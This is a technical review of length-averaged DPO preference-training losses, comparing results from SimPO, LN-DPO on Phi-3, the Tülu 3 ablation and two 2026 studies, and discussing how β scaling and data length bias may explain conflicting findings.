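The SimPO team ran the test on two versions of Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. For Mistral-Base, they fine-tuned the pre-trained model themselves and then trained it on the UltraFeedback pairs, whose answers come from various other models. For Mistral-Instruct, they started from the public chat model, used it to generate five answers to each prompt, and picked the best and the worst with a reward model called PairRM. Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

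Summing the log-likelihoods instead of averaging them cut this win rate from 21.5% to 11.9% for Mistral-Base and from 32.1% to 19.1% for Mistral-Instruct. The authors traced the drop to long, repetitive output. Mistral-Base's answers on AlpacaEval 2 became a quarter longer, although Mistral-Instruct's became slightly shorter.

These effects are large, but one can't expect the same from DPO, because its reference policy already removes some of the problem. The authors also measured the rank correlation between the average log-likelihood of held-out answers and their length. It was 0.82 for SimPO without averaging, 0.34 for SimPO with averaging, and 0.59 for standard DPO. By this measure, the reference policy reduces the correlation about half as much as averaging does.

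SimPO also justifies averaging differently from the Cohere team. It aims to match the reward in training to the quantity that guides generation, which it takes to be roughly the average log-likelihood. But this quantity guides generation only in methods such as beam search, which rank several candidate texts. In the paper's own AlpacaEval 2 runs, the models sampled one token at a time, without computing an average over the answer.

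A revision of the SimPO paper on 7 July 2024, ten days after the Cohere paper came out, added an appendix on DPO with averaged log-ratios, because other researchers had asked whether averaging would help DPO too. The appendix uses the loss that Grinsztajn and colleagues derive. This loss raised Mistral-Base's length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 21.0%, almost as high as SimPO's, but lowered Mistral-Instruct's from 26.8% to 21.7%. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems, Mistral-Base's win rate rose from 10.4% to 15.2% and Mistral-Instruct's fell from 16.3% to 15.6%.

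The authors attribute the split to the data. The preferred answers in the Mistral-Base pairs tend to be longer, while in the Mistral-Instruct pairs the two answers have similar lengths. This explains the gain but not the loss of five points. When two answers are equally long, averaging only rescales β, so a well-chosen β should bring the averaged loss close to standard DPO. The authors list the values they searched for every other method but not for averaged DPO, so a poor choice of β is a plausible cause of the loss.

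Their results also allow a comparison with R-DPO, which corrects DPO by adding a term for the difference in length instead of dividing by length. R-DPO reached 17.4% on Mistral-Base, below averaged DPO, and 27.3% on Mistral-Instruct, well above it. Neither theory nor this experiment settles which correction is better.

### A wide search on Phi-3

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, arrived at the same loss at about the same time and called it LN-DPO. They noted the SimPO appendix but did not cite the Cohere paper. They averaged because log-ratios vary more widely as answers get longer.

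They also tested how each loss performs across many settings, a more practical question than which loss does best at its best setting, because most developers can try only a few. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on pairs about safety and helpfulness, varied the learning rate, the number of epochs and β, and used roughly 86,000 GPU hours. The test prompts came from a different dataset, and a separate reward model scored the answers.

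With the best settings for each loss, LN-DPO's average score was 0.3% higher than DPO's. In a direct comparison, the reward model preferred LN-DPO's answer on 49.5% of prompts and DPO's on 49.0%. The clearest difference was in length. Averaging shortened answers by 15.9%, from about 120 tokens to 101, without lowering their quality, at least as measured by this reward model.

LN-DPO also stayed closer to the SFT model, with a divergence 26% lower than DPO's. Part of that reduction comes from its shorter answers, because the divergence is a sum over tokens. Divided by average answer length, LN-DPO's divergence is about 12% lower than DPO's, while SimPO's, whose answers were 22.9% shorter than DPO's, is slightly higher. This fits the advice of Ahrabian and colleagues, who recommend SimPO as a starting point but LN-DPO where a developer wants to limit drift from the original model.

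Across all settings, LN-DPO did better on average than DPO, and its results dropped less sharply outside its best run. But the β values tested for the two methods covered very different ranges. LN-DPO's β ran from 1 to 3.5, which for answers of 120 tokens corresponds to a standard β between about 0.008 and 0.03. DPO's values were 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, so only the lowest falls within that range. A β of 0.5 keeps the policy very close to the reference model, and Ahrabian and colleagues report that many DPO runs failed to improve on the SFT model at all. Those runs must account for some of DPO's apparent fragility.

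That is probably only part of the explanation. DPO's results became more erratic as β fell, and its best runs were at low β, while LN-DPO's results varied relatively little at comparable regularization strengths. This is the best available evidence that averaging makes β easier to choose, which is close to what Grinsztajn and colleagues suspected. However, they were referring to the best β across different datasets, and this study used only one training set.

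### The test behind Tülu 3

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) chose the averaged loss for its Tülu 3 models in 2024. Its researchers first compared several methods on an early SFT checkpoint, training on UltraFeedback and scoring each method by its average over many benchmarks.

| Loss | β | Learning rate | Epochs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | – | 55.7 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
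| Averaged DPO | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 46.8 |
| Averaged DPO | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 53.4 |
| Averaged DPO | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
| Averaged DPO | 15 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.7 |
| Averaged DPO | 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 56.1 |
| Averaged DPO | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 57.3 |

Averaged DPO was the only method to beat the SFT model. Two SimPO runs scored 51.8 and 52.9, and two runs of reinforcement learning with a reward model scored 54.5 and 55.5.

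The team tried six settings of the averaged loss but only one of DPO. Four of the averaged runs used the same learning rate and number of epochs as the DPO run, and they scored between 46.8 and 55.7, against 55.2 for DPO. The best run, which used the averaged loss, trained for only one epoch. At the same β, cutting training from three epochs to one raised the score by 3.9 points, more than the 2.1 points separating the best run from DPO. The team did not run DPO for a single epoch in this comparison, so the averaged loss may have won because of shorter training. The Cohere summaries also got worse late in training under all four losses.

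The values of β also differ. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that preferred answers in UltraFeedback average 269 tokens and rejected ones 235. At about 250 tokens, DPO's β of 0.1 corresponds to an averaged β of 25, higher than any value in the table. All six averaged runs therefore constrained a typical answer less closely to the reference policy than the DPO run did. In the four runs that differ only in β, the score rises steadily as β increases.

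This was a sensible use of a limited budget for a team that needed a good setting, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

### Less favourable results in 2026

Huang and colleagues tested averaging while developing a method that gives more weight to important tokens. They prompt the model to judge which of two answers is better, record its attention to each token during the judgment, and use those values as weights in a DPO loss. The weights in each answer add up to 1, and the standard version multiplies them by the answer's length so that the total weight matches DPO's. Leaving out that multiplication gives a weighted form of the averaged loss.

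They tried both versions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Measure | With the length factor | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled win rate | 60.8% | 62.0% |
| AlpacaEval, raw win rate | 58.3% | 55.7% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.19 | 6.79 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 52.1% | 44.6% |

A badly scaled β is an unlikely explanation here. Huang and colleagues knew that averaging weakens the tie to the reference policy, and they raised β from 0.005 to 2.0 to compensate. Answers in their training pairs average about 360 tokens, which would call for a β of 1.8. They tried only 2.0, but that is close to the right value for a typical pair.

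Huang and colleagues suspect instead that averaging departs from the original goal of reinforcement learning, because the policy then maximises the average reward per token rather than the total for the answer. This argument requires an answer's reward to be a sum over its tokens, but a judge who scores each answer as a whole gives no rewards for individual tokens. Another possibility is that the policy trained with the averaged loss wrote shorter answers, which would explain why the raw win rate fell while the length-controlled one rose, and why the two benchmarks without a length correction showed the largest losses. Huang and colleagues do not report answer lengths for this test, so this remains a guess.

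The second unfavourable result comes from Im and colleagues, who also ran averaged DPO without their penalty on changes in the two answers' combined probability. They trained three models on UltraFeedback and compared the models' answers with GPT-3.5's on the older AlpacaEval 1.

| Model | DPO | Averaged DPO, no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 94.7% | 93.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 91.7% | 91.3% |
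| OLMo-7B-SFT | 79.6% | 78.4% |

Averaging did slightly worse on all three. With 805 questions, the standard error is about 0.9 points for a win rate near 93% and about 1.4 for one near 79%, so none of the gaps is strong evidence on its own. This benchmark also doesn't correct for length. The paper has AlpacaEval 2 scores too, but its two tables give different results for the penalised method. For the Llama model, the length-controlled win rate is 25.0% in one and 29.4% in the other, so comparing DPO's score from one table with the averaged score from the other would be unsafe.

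For the averaged loss, Im and colleagues searched values of β up to 3. With the standard loss, their best β for the Mistral and OLMo models was 0.03. For 250-token responses, this is equivalent to about 7.5 in the averaged loss, well above the search range. The best β for the Llama model was 0.01, equivalent to 2.5, which is within the range. The Llama model also had the smallest gap in results between the two losses. Three models are too few to confirm the pattern, but the differences might well have disappeared with a wider search.

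### Can tuning explain the conflict?

Tuning explains some of the difference in results. The Tülu 3 gain could come from a shorter training run, and the small deficits in the study by Im and colleagues could come from a hyperparameter search whose range ended too low. The two losses were not tuned equally well in either comparison.

The effect of averaging also seems to depend on the data. SimPO reports that averaging helped DPO on the original UltraFeedback pairs, where the preferred answer is longer on average, but hurt it on pairs that the model had written and PairRM had ranked. Huang and colleagues used pairs of the second kind, in which preferred answers averaged 357 tokens and rejected ones 366, and averaging hurt on two of their three benchmarks. These results are roughly what one would expect if averaging mainly stops a policy from exploiting a length bias in the data, since it would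 have little to correct when the bias is absent.

Having little to correct would explain a lack of effect, but the measured effect was negative. One possible cause is that averaging ties the model less closely to the reference policy on long answers, which no single β can undo. This would matter even if the two answers in every pair had equal lengths, because some pairs would still be longer than others. Testing this would require training with both losses over equivalent ranges of β, on data with and without a length bias, and repeating the runs.

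### Adoption in models and libraries

Ai2 used the averaged loss for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3, with a β of 5 and a single epoch, and has also used it for its OLMo models. Liquid AI, which builds small models for phones and laptops, used length-normalised preference training for LFM2 in 2025. Limite 1B followed in November 2026, with the same β as Tülu 3. Hugging Face added the loss to its TRL library in 2026 as an option called "sigmoid_norm". TRL had already been averaging log-likelihoods in its IPO loss for two years.

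Ai2 and Hugging Face both credit SimPO for the loss, which is understandable because SimPO made averaging well known and its July appendix contains the exact formula. But the Cohere paper had already presented the version these developers use, which includes a reference policy, and had given a derivation that the appendix lacks.

Several teams found the averaged loss good enough to use in models they released. It's unclear how much averaging contributed to those models, because their quality also depends on their data, their SFT stage and many other choices. Developers also copy recipes that worked for others. These five adoptions are therefore much weaker evidence for averaging than five independent comparisons would be.

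### Averaging in reinforcement learning

Grinsztajn and colleagues suggested extending averaging to reinforcement learning. Two methods from 2025 are relevant to that idea, though neither tests it. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares the current policy with the earlier version that wrote an answer. It divides the log-ratio between them by the answer's length before turning it back into a ratio, which keeps the ratios for short and long answers in a similar range. Dr. GRPO removes division by length from GRPO's loss because it weakens the penalty on long wrong answers. The gradient of GSPO's ratio also contains a factor of one over the length, so the same objection appears to apply there. Whether averaging helps in reinforcement learning thus depends on whether unstable ratios on long answers or weak penalties for long mistakes are the worse problem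 in practice.
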